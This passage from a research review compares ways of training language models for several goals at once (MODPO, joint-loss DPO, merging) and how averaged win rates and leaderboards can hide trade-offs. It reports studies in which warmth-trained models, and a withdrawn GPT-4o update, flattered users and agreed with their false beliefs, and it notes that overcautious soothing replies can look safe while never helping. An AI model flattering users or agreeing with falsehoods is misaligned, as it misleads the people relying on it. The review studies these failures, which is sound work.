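Chen and colleagues conclude that the drop in safety comes from the optimization, not from attunement itself. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the instruction named both qualities while the training pairs penalized only one failure. Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers also complicates their conclusion, because it lowered Qwen3-8B's persistence to 0.35 and left attunement near parity at 0.52.

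Rejecting confrontational answers therefore can't be the only way a model loses persistence, and the good answers may have contributed too. The researchers had a language model write many of the good answers and told it not to warn or persuade, and to ask at most one gentle question to keep the subject open. A model that imitates such answers may become less persistent than its base model, even if each answer scores well on its own.

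### MODPO's correction for a second criterion

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced MODPO, the method behind the empathy-and-safety model. It uses scores from a safety reward model to change how much each empathy pair counts. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta d - w_s m}{w_e}\right)\right], \qquad m = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

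The weights $w_e$ and $w_s$ are the importance given to empathy and safety, and they add up to 1. The function $s$ is the safety score, so the margin $m$ is positive when the more empathetic answer is also safer and negative when it is less safe.

The push factor becomes $\sigma\big((w_s m - \beta d)/w_e\big)$. At the start of training $d$ is zero, and Beikzadeh and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so the push factor is $\sigma(m)$. If the empathetic winner scores 2 points lower on safety, the push factor is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. If it scores 2 points higher, the push factor is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, so that pair pushes the model more than seven times as hard. When the two answers are equally safe, the factor is 0.5, as in DPO.

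MODPO always pushes the model towards the winner of a pair. When the winner is the less safe answer, the push is weak, and other pairs have to outweigh it. The next table shows this for 100 invented pairs whose answers differ by 2 points on safety. The total is the sum of the push factors for pairs with the safer winner, minus the sum for the rest. A positive total means training begins by making the model safer.

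| Pairs with a safer winner | Pairs with a less safe winner | DPO | MODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | −20 | +18 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | +38 |
| 70 | 30 | +20 | +58 |

In the first row, DPO makes the model less safe, while MODPO makes it safer using the same pairs. In the second row, which may matter more for the counselling study, empathy and safety are unrelated in the pairs, so DPO leaves safety unchanged while MODPO improves it. A model trained with DPO would therefore fall behind on safety without becoming less safe. It would also fall behind in the third row, where both methods make the model safer but MODPO does so faster.

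The ranking of two trained models can therefore reverse between empathy and safety even when the two criteria don't conflict in the data. This fits the counselling results, in which the empathy-only model ranked below the models trained on both criteria in safety, but above the base model. The empathy-and-safety model beat the base model on safety for 69.8% of the questions.

The accuracy of the safety score limits the correction. If the reward model misses a difference between two answers, $m$ is zero and the pair has the same push factor as in DPO. This would happen with the pair about the quit date if the second criterion were persistence, because both answers scored 3.

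Adding criteria also dilutes the influence of each one. In the ideal result of MODPO training, $\beta d$ equals the weighted sum of the differences between the two answers on all criteria. With two equally weighted criteria, safety has a weight of one half, and with six it would have a weight of one sixth. Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest that this kind of dilution is why their six-criteria model beat the base model on safety on only about 54% of questions.

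### Joint-loss training and merging

Joint-Loss DPO needs no safety reward model, because it learns from safety pairs directly. For one question, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta w_e d_e + \beta w_s d_s\right)$$

Here $d_e$ and $d_s$ are the values of $d$ for the empathy pair and the safety pair. Both pairs come from the same five answers, so one answer can appear in both. If the most empathetic answer is also the least safe, it is the winner of the empathy pair and the loser of the safety pair. With equal weights, training then neither raises nor lowers that answer's probability. MODPO would still raise it a little if the answer won its empathy pair.

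But the two pairs also share a single push factor, so progress on empathy can slow training on safety. Suppose the model has learned the empathy pair so well that $\beta d_e$ is 4 and has learned nothing from the safety pair, so $d_s$ is 0. With equal weights the sum is 2, and the push factor for both pairs falls to 0.12. With two separate losses, the safety pair's push factor would have stayed at 0.5.

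Zhou and colleagues tested DPO loss weighting, which trains on both sets of pairs at once and gives each set's loss its own weight. They also tested merging, the method behind DPO_Soup, which lets a developer change the balance between empathy and safety later without more training. However, a model's behavior does not change in proportion to its parameters, so a model halfway between an empathetic one and a safe one need not be half as good at each.

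MODPO did better than loss weighting and merging in Zhou and colleagues' comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two existing reward models supplied the preferences and also scored the results, so the test was fair to all the methods but didn't show what people would prefer. When the researchers used human preferences, they compared MODPO only with a form of reinforcement learning. The counselling study gives some further support, since the merged model ranked below both MODPO_Empathy and Joint-Loss DPO on each criterion.

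Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested merging on an easier task. They trained MODPO models at a series of weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, merged models with neighboring weightings, and compared the result with a model trained directly at the weighting in between. Merging helped cover weightings they had not trained for, but it did not consistently match direct training.

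### Conflict in the data and conflict between the goals

Two criteria conflict on a training pair when they choose different winners. Tsoi and Dönmez counted how often this happened in HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers on several qualities. They then trained MODPO models for helpfulness and one other quality at several weights and checked whether both had improved:

| Second quality | Pairs in conflict with helpfulness | Weights at which both improved |
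|---|---|---|
| correctness | 2.7% | all |
| coherence | 6.7% | all |
| complexity | 20.2% | two of five |
| greater length | 22.6% | one |
| brevity | 77.4% | none |

In this data, the conflict rate predicted quite well whether one model could improve on both qualities, but it failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. There, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness each conflicted with helpfulness on fewer than 20% of the pairs, yet every trained model scored lower than its starting model on the quality paired with helpfulness.

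Much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness arose because the models had learned to ramble. The trained models produced answers of up to about 970 words, and nearly all of them repeated themselves. When Tsoi and Dönmez prevented the repetition, the scores on both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict much more often. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), reward models for the two qualities agreed on which of two answers was better in about 26% of pairs, using questions from two widely used datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Unrelated scores would agree on half of the pairs.

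*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) separates informative conflicts between criteria from uninformative ones. In one informative case, a user asks for a senator's home address. The answer that supplies an address scores about 10 points higher on helpfulness and 45 points lower on harmlessness than the answer that declines. In an uninformative case, both answers are refusals with the same ending, and the criteria rank them differently only because the phrasing differs. A plain conflict rate counts both cases equally.

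In an example from the same paper, a user wants help with a phishing website, which would steal visitors' personal data. Compared with a bare refusal, an answer that refuses and offers help with something legitimate loses a little harmlessness but gains far more helpfulness. If the training data contained only bare refusals and working instructions for phishing, helpfulness and harmlessness would look much harder to combine than they are.

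Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that the questions themselves create much of the conflict. Their starting model gave harmless answers 46.73% of the time. Training it with DPO for helpfulness alone raised its helpfulness win rate against the starting model from 50% to 68.32%, but cut harmless answers to 30.00%. Training for safety alone raised harmless answers to 90.38%, but lowered the helpfulness win rate to 35.90%. Unlike in the counselling study, training for one quality left the model worse on the other than when it started.

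Huang and colleagues then had a model write 16, 32 or 64 answers to each question. On questions that only tested safety, more than 30% of the answers received the lowest helpfulness score, and writing more did not help. They concluded that such questions leave little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful. They rewrote the questions to include a second, legitimate request and selected training pairs from the new answers. This raised the average score across the criteria by 4.6% when they trained for all the criteria at once.

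Their results before the rewriting already weaken the case that the trade-off is unavoidable. They trained a model on safety and helpfulness questions together, with the best safe answer as the winner and the worst unsafe answer, where there was one, as the loser. The model reached 99.52% on harmlessness and 54.41% on helpfulness, improving on the starting model in both. It would still rank below the helpfulness-only model on helpfulness, so a ranking would show a reversal between the two models even though one had improved on both qualities.

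*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) gives similar evidence from models trained with DPO on one criterion and then on another. On HH-RLHF, the second round partly undid the first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed stable, and on UltraFeedback the two criteria improved together. The results depended on how the criteria were related in the data.

Some conflicts between criteria are still unavoidable. No answer can both give out the senator's address and protect it. If a counselling client asks for a promise to keep a suicide plan secret, a safe reply has to disappoint them. But for many of the posts in the counselling study, it may have been possible to write a reply that was both the warmest and the safest, even if none of the base model's five attempts was both.

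Beikzadeh and colleagues could check how much empathy and safety conflicted in their training data. Their simulated patients ranked the same answers on both criteria, so they would only need to count how often the most empathetic answer to a question ranked below the least empathetic one on safety. A rate well above half would mean that training on the empathy pairs itself made the model less safe. A rate near or below half would mean that the empathy-only model fell behind mainly because the others were trained for safety and it was not.

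## Reversals in other studies and in current models

The counselling and motivational interviewing experiments trained only small models and judged them on short replies to people seeking help. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested models up to the size of GPT-4o on questions with checkable answers. They retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warm versions made more factual errors and were more likely to agree with users who were wrong (sycophancy).

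### Warmer models that made more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues call a model warm if its answers lead users to infer good intentions and see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable. Warmth in this sense is broader than empathy, but the training encouraged much of what the counselling judges looked for, including validating language and expressions of empathy.

The researchers started with real conversations between people and language models. The dataset had 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers rewrote each of the models' replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and used the new replies for supervised fine-tuning of five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

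Both versions of each model then answered 500 questions from each of three tests and all 125 from a fourth. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marks against people's. They also repeated the questions with additions, such as a sentence about the user's mood or a false belief. In all, they collected more than 400,000 responses, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where they work. On the questions without additions, the warm versions made more errors on every test:

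| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 4.9 points |

These four increases average 6.8 percentage points. The estimated increase is 7.43 points in a regression that controls for differences between models and tests. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so this is a large change, averaging about 60% of each test's original error rate.

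The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 10 to 30 points, which can only describe particular models or conditions. The Institute's press release changes this to 10 to 30% more mistakes, which is a different measure. If an error rate goes from 10% to 20%, it has risen by 10 points, but there are 100% more mistakes.

The gap between warm and original models was wider for users like those a counselling model is likely to serve. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

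Some warm models hedged even when the user showed no sign of holding a false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a user asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answers that they were and that the evidence is overwhelming, while the warm model answers that opinions differ and some people have doubts.

Each of the five warm models therefore ranks above its original on warmth but below it on accuracy, so the ranking reverses in all five pairs. These reversals involve an absolute loss of accuracy, whereas the empathy-only model in the counselling study still ranked above its base on safety.

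### Whether warmth was the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold versions made fewer errors than the warm versions across all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of those conditions. The conversations and the training procedure are therefore unlikely to explain the warm versions' additional errors.

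The study leaves open which part of a warm style raised the error rate. The researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. They could check one such difference, length. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. After the researchers controlled for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 percentage points higher.

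Ibrahim and colleagues suspected from the start that warm language in human writing tends to appear alongside a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns more of one may also learn more of the other. Similarly, in the motivational interviewing experiment, the model learned to drop directive phrases and also became less persistent. Such a link would also explain how the damage could occur without rejected answers in the training, unlike the empathy-only model's drop in the counselling study.

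Instructing models to be warm did less harm than training them to be warm. In the earlier version of the paper, instructions raised errors by up to 14 points on one model and 12 on another when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of training. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a one-sentence instruction made a model more attuned than training did, without a larger drop in persistence.

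The study covers accuracy and sycophancy, which are only part of safety. It did not test whether a model recognizes a crisis or refers somebody to a professional when needed. It also included AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and the warm and original models refused these at similar rates. The warm models were therefore about as safe as the originals if safety means refusing harmful requests, but much less safe if it means correcting a sad user's false medical belief.

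### Six methods compared on five criteria

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from a student workshop at a European computational linguistics conference, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) changed the training method but kept the goals the same, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues changed the goal.

They started with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instructions. They then trained four copies on the same mixture of general and safety preferences, one each with DPO, PPO (a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback), KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. ORPO combines SFT with a preference for the winning answer and uses no reference model.

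Another method, best-of-16, does not train the language model further. The SFT model generates 16 answers to each question, and PPO's reward model selects one.

For most criteria, Llama-3.1-70B judged whether a model's answer was at least as good as a fixed reference answer. The scores therefore don't depend on an opponent pool. The paper shows many of the results only in charts, but its text gives this much of the order:

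| Criterion | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality on unfamiliar questions | DPO and KTO | SFT |
| Safety | DPO, with PPO close behind | ORPO among the four trained methods |
| Proactivity | DPO | not given |
| Conciseness | PPO | DPO and KTO, often below SFT |
| Diversity of answers | SFT and ORPO on one measure, with little difference overall | PPO, DPO and KTO on the same measure |

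Proactivity here has a narrow meaning. It measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers a safe alternative or some guidance.

DPO scores higher than PPO on proactivity but lower on conciseness, although both learned from the same preferences. Janiak and colleagues attribute both results to the length of DPO's answers. A long refusal can include an alternative, but long replies to ordinary questions contain text the user didn't ask for. A developer who looked only at harmful requests would miss this drawback.

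The ranking by conciseness is the least certain. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on 98.4% of verdicts about whether a model had wrongly complied with a harmful request, but on only 63.2% of verdicts about conciseness. With two possible verdicts, random labels could have matched about half the time. The answers the annotators checked came from four other models, so even the 98.4% agreement is only indirect evidence of how well the judge assessed the six methods.

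The next table shows the paper's exact rates of wrongly complying with harmful requests, at a setting that makes the models' answers more varied. The training data included requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, but none from BeaverTails or DataAdvisor.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
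| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |

The methods rank differently on PKU-SafeRLHF and DataAdvisor even though the criterion is the same. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 3 reverse, which gives a tau of 0.6. Two of these reversals involve small gaps. DPO and PPO were less than half a point apart on DataAdvisor, and ORPO and best-of-16 were almost level on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reversal between PPO and KTO matters more. KTO looked slightly safer on the familiar kind of request in PKU-SafeRLHF, but on DataAdvisor it complied with about a third of the harmful requests, compared with one in fifty for PPO.

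SFT's last place is weak evidence about supervised fine-tuning in general, because the SFT model was trained only on general instructions, with no safety data. Best-of-16 selected from that model's answers, so the lack of safety data put it at a disadvantage too.

### Two measures of empathy that disagree

Rankings can also change when a criterion keeps its name but its definition changes. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests empathy by scoring how far a reply moves a person towards what they need. One language model plays a user with a fixed personality and long-term memories, and another judges whether each reply helps or hinders the user in three ways: understanding the problem, feeling accepted and being able to act.

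The judge's marks form a vector $\vec{v}$ with one number for each. Another vector, $\vec{v}^{\,*}$, has length 1 and points in the direction of the user's needs. The reply's score is

$$\Delta E = \vec{v} \cdot \vec{v}^{\,*} = \|\vec{v}\| \cos\theta$$

where $\|\vec{v}\|$ is the strength of the reply's effect and $\theta$ is the angle between that effect and the user's needs.

In an invented example, a user already understands the problem but feels ashamed and stuck, so $\vec{v}^{\,*}$ is (0, 0.6, 0.8). One reply is full of sympathy and tells the user to stop thinking about the problem. It scores 5 for acceptance but −3 for ability to act. A plainer reply briefly acknowledges the shame and suggests one manageable step. It scores 2 for acceptance and 3 for ability to act.

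| Reply | Strength | Score $\Delta E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full of sympathy | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Plain, with one step | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The sympathetic reply has the stronger effect, but the plain reply produces six times as much progress for this user, so rankings by strength and by progress would put the two replies in opposite orders.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced each of 98 replies with a showy but deliberately empty substitute made of comforting platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell by 4.36 on average, and it fell in 81.6% of cases. A cruder measure rose by 1.65 on average, favoring the substitutes. The paper's text describes this measure as the strength of the reply alone, while a table labels it a direct verdict from a language model without written criteria.

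Much of the improvement may come from the written criteria, and little from the geometry. When the researchers kept the criteria but used a simple weighted sum of the marks, the score fell in 85.9% of cases, slightly more often than with the full method. The average fall was much smaller, but the two scores may not be on the same scale.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept 251 replies the same but changed the user's needs. Scores fell in 72.5% of cases, so a reply that suits one person may not suit another. But the median fall was only 0.17, and some decline was likely because the test included only replies that started with positive scores.

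These tests show that the measure penalizes what its designers regard as false empathy. They don't involve patients, so they don't show that anybody would feel better. They do suggest that excessive caution has a drawback. The measure is meant to detect repeated soothing that leads nowhere, among other failures, so a model that avoids risk by offering comfort and never helping with the problem could do well on safety and poorly on this kind of empathy. A judge who rated single replies for warmth might not notice that the model never helps.

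### What users and leaderboards reward

Companies have a commercial reason to make models warm. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical. Personality can also win votes on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and *Personality and Persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how winning there became a mark of prestige for AI companies.

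OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in tests with users, but those tests did not measure how readily the model flattered people and agreed with them. OpenAI withdrew the update after public complaints. People often like being agreed with, so the update could do well in the tests despite the model's flattery, and collecting more votes on what users liked would not have revealed the problem.

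Sycophancy persists in newer models and varies by subject. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of all these conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A model could therefore seem frank on a test made up mostly of work or money questions but be much less frank with a user asking whether to leave a partner. Anthropic measured only its own models, so these figures can't show how Claude ranks against its competitors.

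Some leaderboards publish enough detail for readers to look for reversals themselves. In May 2025, EQ-Bench, which ranks models on emotional intelligence, showed a safety score beside each model but did not count it towards the ranking. Readers could sort the models by safety and compare that order with the published ranking.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has recently added AA-PersonalityBench, which measures how models communicate, not whether they are correct. According to the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, judges score 30 personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes. The company also measures 21 characteristics of the text. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, uses nine other tests. Scoring style and correctness separately makes reversals between them easier to find. Finding reversals within the personality results will depend on how the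 traits are grouped. If friendliness and sycophancy contribute to different indexes, a reader can compare the two rankings, but an index that mixed them could give the same score to a model that is friendly and frank and to one that is aloof and flattering.

Well before these leaderboards, Safe RLHF, a method for training models with human feedback, collected separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness so that annotators did not have to weigh one against the other. The PKU-SafeRLHF data that Janiak and colleagues used likewise records which of two answers is better and, separately, which is safer. For that data, they used only answers that were both better and safer as references, which avoids examples where the two labels conflict. The references therefore cannot show what a good response looks like when neither answer is both better and safer.

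### Where rankings agree

The results so far come mostly from comparisons between versions of one model. This is the right design for finding out what training does, but it removes one of the main reasons two rankings might agree, which is that a more capable model may be better at many things at once. A model has to detect a hint of suicide before it can respond to it, and it has to have information about a dangerous drug interaction before it can warn a patient. If the models in a comparison differ greatly in ability, the stronger ones may lead on both empathy and safety, and the trade-offs between similar models would affect only a few places in the ranking.

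Charts in Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth study show that even the warm GPT-4o made fewer errors than the original Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking the five original models and their five warm versions together would involve 45 pairs. In the five pairs that match a model with its own warm version, the warm version ranks higher on warmth and lower on accuracy. The other 40 pairs compare different base models, and a large difference in ability can outweigh the effect of warmth on accuracy. For a user choosing between GPT-4o and a much smaller model, the base model would be a better guide to accuracy than tone.

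The warm models also kept most of their other abilities. They scored close to the original models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A ranking of the ten models on mathematics would therefore have changed little after the warmth training, and it would not have shown that some of them had begun to agree with users' false beliefs.

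Factuality and safety also went together to some extent in the comparison of six methods. DPO was among the strongest on both, and the SFT model was the weakest on factuality and complied with the most harmful requests. The highest rate the paper reports for DPO refusing harmless requests is 2.2%, so its safety did not come from refusing everything.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Giving the models information about the user made their answers more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on whether they kept their own view of the facts depended on the role they were playing. This suggests that emotional closeness does not always reduce independence.

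None of this establishes that empathy and safety rankings agree across current models in general. That would take a broad pool of them, judged on both criteria with the same questions, and the studies above either use versions of a few older models or measure something narrower than safety. The evidence for reversals is firmer, though it varies a good deal between studies:

| Study | Criteria | What reversed | Strength of evidence |
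|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | warmth and accuracy | all five warm models against their own originals | strong for accuracy and sycophancy, with cold controls on three models; no test of crisis handling |
| Janiak and colleagues | proactivity and conciseness | DPO against PPO | moderate; same training preferences, but people and the judge often disagreed on conciseness |
| Zhang and colleagues | progress towards a user's needs and a cruder measure of empathy | showy replies against the replies they replaced | limited; 98 constructed cases and no patients |

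## What averaged win rates hide

When a leaderboard gives each model a single score, that score is usually an average over both opponents and criteria. Either kind of averaging can put a model first that a reader would reject after seeing the separate results.

### Empathy and safety in one score

The simplest way to combine the counselling results is to take the mean of each model's average win rates on empathy and safety. Another is to rescale each criterion before averaging, so that the lowest of its five published figures becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

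| Model | Plain mean | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| DPO_Empathy (empathy-only) | 70.7 | 0.58 |
| MODPO_Empathy (empathy-and-safety) | 70.1 | 0.89 |
| Joint-Loss DPO | 66.8 | 0.84 |
| DPO_Soup | 55.5 | 0.60 |
| SFT_Empathy | 32.9 | 0.00 |

The empathy-only model ranks first by the plain mean, although it ranks fourth on safety. After rescaling, it ranks fourth overall and the empathy-and-safety model has a clear lead.

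The two methods disagree because the figures span 72.7 points on empathy and only 17.9 on safety, so equal weights give empathy much more influence over the order. The plain mean ranks the five models exactly as empathy alone does. A leaderboard's publisher could truthfully say that safety makes up half of the score, even though dropping safety would not change the ranking.

Rescaling also favors safety, because it makes one point of safety count as much as about four points of empathy. This is equivalent to averaging the original scores with 80% of the weight on safety. The resulting order matches the safety ranking except for MODPO_Empathy and Joint-Loss DPO, which are only 0.1 points apart on safety.

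Whether rescaling is better than the plain mean depends on why the safety figures are so close together. If the answers were about equally safe, rescaling exaggerates trivial differences. But the judge may have had trouble telling which answer was safer, which would make its verdicts partly random and pull every win rate towards 50%. In that case, the plain mean gives the least influence to the criterion that the judge assesses worst. The win rates can't show which explanation is right, because a judge records narrow and overwhelming wins in the same way.

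Rescaling also makes every score depend on the worst model. If SFT_Empathy is left out, the empathy-only model moves from just below DPO_Soup to well above it (0.50 against 0.36). The change at the top is more robust, because the empathy-only model would stay ahead of the empathy-and-safety model after rescaling only if the safety figures spanned more than 67 points. The highest safety figure is 62.7, so the missing averages for the base model and GPT-4o can't widen the range that far.

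The empathy-only model's lead in the plain mean is much more fragile. Each model took part in 3,600 comparisons per criterion (600 questions against each of six opponents), and changing about 43 of the empathy-only model's results on either criterion would erase its lead.

### Opposite changes that cancel out

In the motivational interviewing experiment, a win rate of 0.50 meant no difference from the untrained model. Averaging goal persistence and relational attunement gives these results for Qwen3-8B:

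| Change to the model | Persistence | Attunement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.525 |
| Training against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| The same, with a looser tie to the base | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.495 |
| One sentence of instructions, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The mean win rates show little change from any of the three kinds of training. Training against capitulation did leave the model almost unchanged, but the model in the third row lost to its base on persistence in about three out of four comparisons and won on attunement about as often. Its mean hides these changes because the gain and the loss were almost equal.

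The added instruction has the highest mean of the four, because attunement rose much more than persistence fell. Averaging misleads most when a method gains about as much on one quality as it loses on another, and that case matters most to someone looking for reversals.

Averaging can also hide differences between single answers. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it pursued the client's goal and on how well it honored their feelings. An answer that gives up on the goal but fully honors the client's feelings can score 0 and 3, and one that pursues the goal by lecturing them can score 3 and 0. Both average 1.5, although a supervisor would correct them in opposite ways. Instead of averaging, the researchers sorted answers into four groups by whether each score was at least 2, which keeps these two kinds of answer apart. They also found almost no correlation between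 the two scores (−0.07), so neither could replace the other.

### The model that beats everyone and comes second

Averaging win rates over opponents can rank a model below one it beats, even on a single criterion. Suppose model A beats B on 55% of questions and C on 60%, while B beats C on 90%. A wins both match-ups, but its average win rate is 57.5%, while B's is 67.5% because B beats C so often. Removing C puts A ahead of B, 55% to 45%.

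Voting theorists call a candidate that beats every other one head to head a Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century mathematician. A is the Condorcet winner here, but whether it deserves first place depends on what happens on individual questions. This is one way the three models could have placed on 100 questions:

| | First | Second | Third | Average rank | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
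| A | 55 | 5 | 40 | 1.85 | 57.5% |
| B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 1.65 | 67.5% |
| C | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.50 | 25.0% |

A gives the best answer more often than B, but it also gives the worst answer four times as often. B may well be the better choice for a counselling service that wants to avoid bad answers, so the average isn't simply wrong. But a reader who sees only the averages, 67.5% for B and 57.5% for A, would be likely to assume, incorrectly, that B usually gives a better answer than A.

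Averaging doesn't explain the reversal in the counselling study. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that the empathy-only model beat each of its opponents head to head on empathy, but lost head to head to both MODPO_Empathy and Joint-Loss DPO on safety.

### Average rank and the Borda count

The table also shows that average win rate and average rank contain the same information. If $\bar{r}_j$ is model $j$'s average rank among $M$ models, then

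$$\overline{W}_j = \frac{M-\bar{r}_j}{M-1}$$

because a model in first place has beaten all $M-1$ opponents, a model in second place has beaten all but one, and so on. For the counselling models, a rank on one question can be defined as one plus the number of opponents with a better answer. The empathy-only model's 93.6% then becomes an average rank of 1.4 out of seven on empathy, and its 47.8% becomes 4.1 on safety. The empathy-and-safety model averages 2.3 and 3.2. Each of these two models is ahead of the other by about one place on its stronger criterion, which may be easier to picture than a gap of 15 or 16 points.

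The Borda count, a voting rule from 1781, also counts beaten opponents. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for each candidate ranked below it. When the rule is applied to models, each question's ranking of the models counts as one ballot. Gordienko and colleagues note that, without ties, the Borda count and the mean win rate always give the same order.

They also share the weakness that adding near-copies of one candidate can change which of the others wins. In the example with A, B and C, adding a copy of C widens B's lead over A from 10 points to almost 17. Adding five copies of B instead puts A narrowly ahead, because A beats every copy and B only draws with them.

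*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies this problem in the preference data used to train reward models. It proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a test where language models judged answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies distorted the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

Rankings of models seldom include such a correction, even though researchers often compare several versions of one model, as in the counselling study.

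### When Bradley–Terry scores give the same order

Leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry scores may seem to avoid these problems, because the method estimates each model's strength from all the results together. But the scores and average win rates give the same order when every pair of models meets equally often, and Procaccia and colleagues prove a relationship that explains why. With $r_j$ as the score that the method gives model $j$ and $\widehat{W}_j$ as the average win rate that the scores predict for it,

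$$\overline{W}_j = \lambda r_j + \widehat{W}_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate, so both terms on the right rise together. A model with a higher score must therefore have a higher average win rate too.

Fitting the scores to A, B and C, with $\lambda$ close to zero, gives these predictions:

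| | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 43% |
| A against C | 60% | 72% |
| B against C | 90% | 78% |

The predictions match each model's average but are wrong about which of A and B beats the other. A single strength score per model can't represent a case where one model narrowly beats another but does much worse than it against a third.

A Bradley–Terry ranking can differ from a ranking by average win rate when some pairs meet more often than others. If A and B met ten times as often as either met C, A would rank first under Bradley–Terry, because the many comparisons between A and B would outweigh the few involving C. A public leaderboard's ranking can therefore depend partly on which match-ups it schedules.

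### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge's preferences are cyclic if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose each of these wins happens on 60% of questions. All three models then average 50% and look equal, even though every match-up has a clear winner. If C's win rate over A falls to 55%, A averages 52.5%, B 50% and C 47.5%. A now ranks first and C last, although C still beats A, because averaging can produce an order even when the judge's preferences are cyclic.

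Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in the verdicts of two older OpenAI models. When these judges compared groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on about 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's were most often cyclic when the three models were similar in quality. The judges' tendency to favor the answer in one position was part of the cause, but some cycles remained when the order of the answers didn't affect the verdicts. Letting the judge declare ties produced more cycles, and so did asking it to reason step by step.

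Most cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. They found none among the 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, and only a few when it judged each pair once in a random order. The counselling study also balanced the order of the answers, which should similarly reduce cycles.

Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the ranked models, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences like this matter most when a leaderboard compares every model with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the fixed opponent in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all the rankings.

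### Overall preference as an average with unknown weights

When a judge gives an overall preference, the weights are the judge's own. In a simple model of such a verdict, the judge prefers the first answer when

$$w_e d_e + w_s d_s > 0$$

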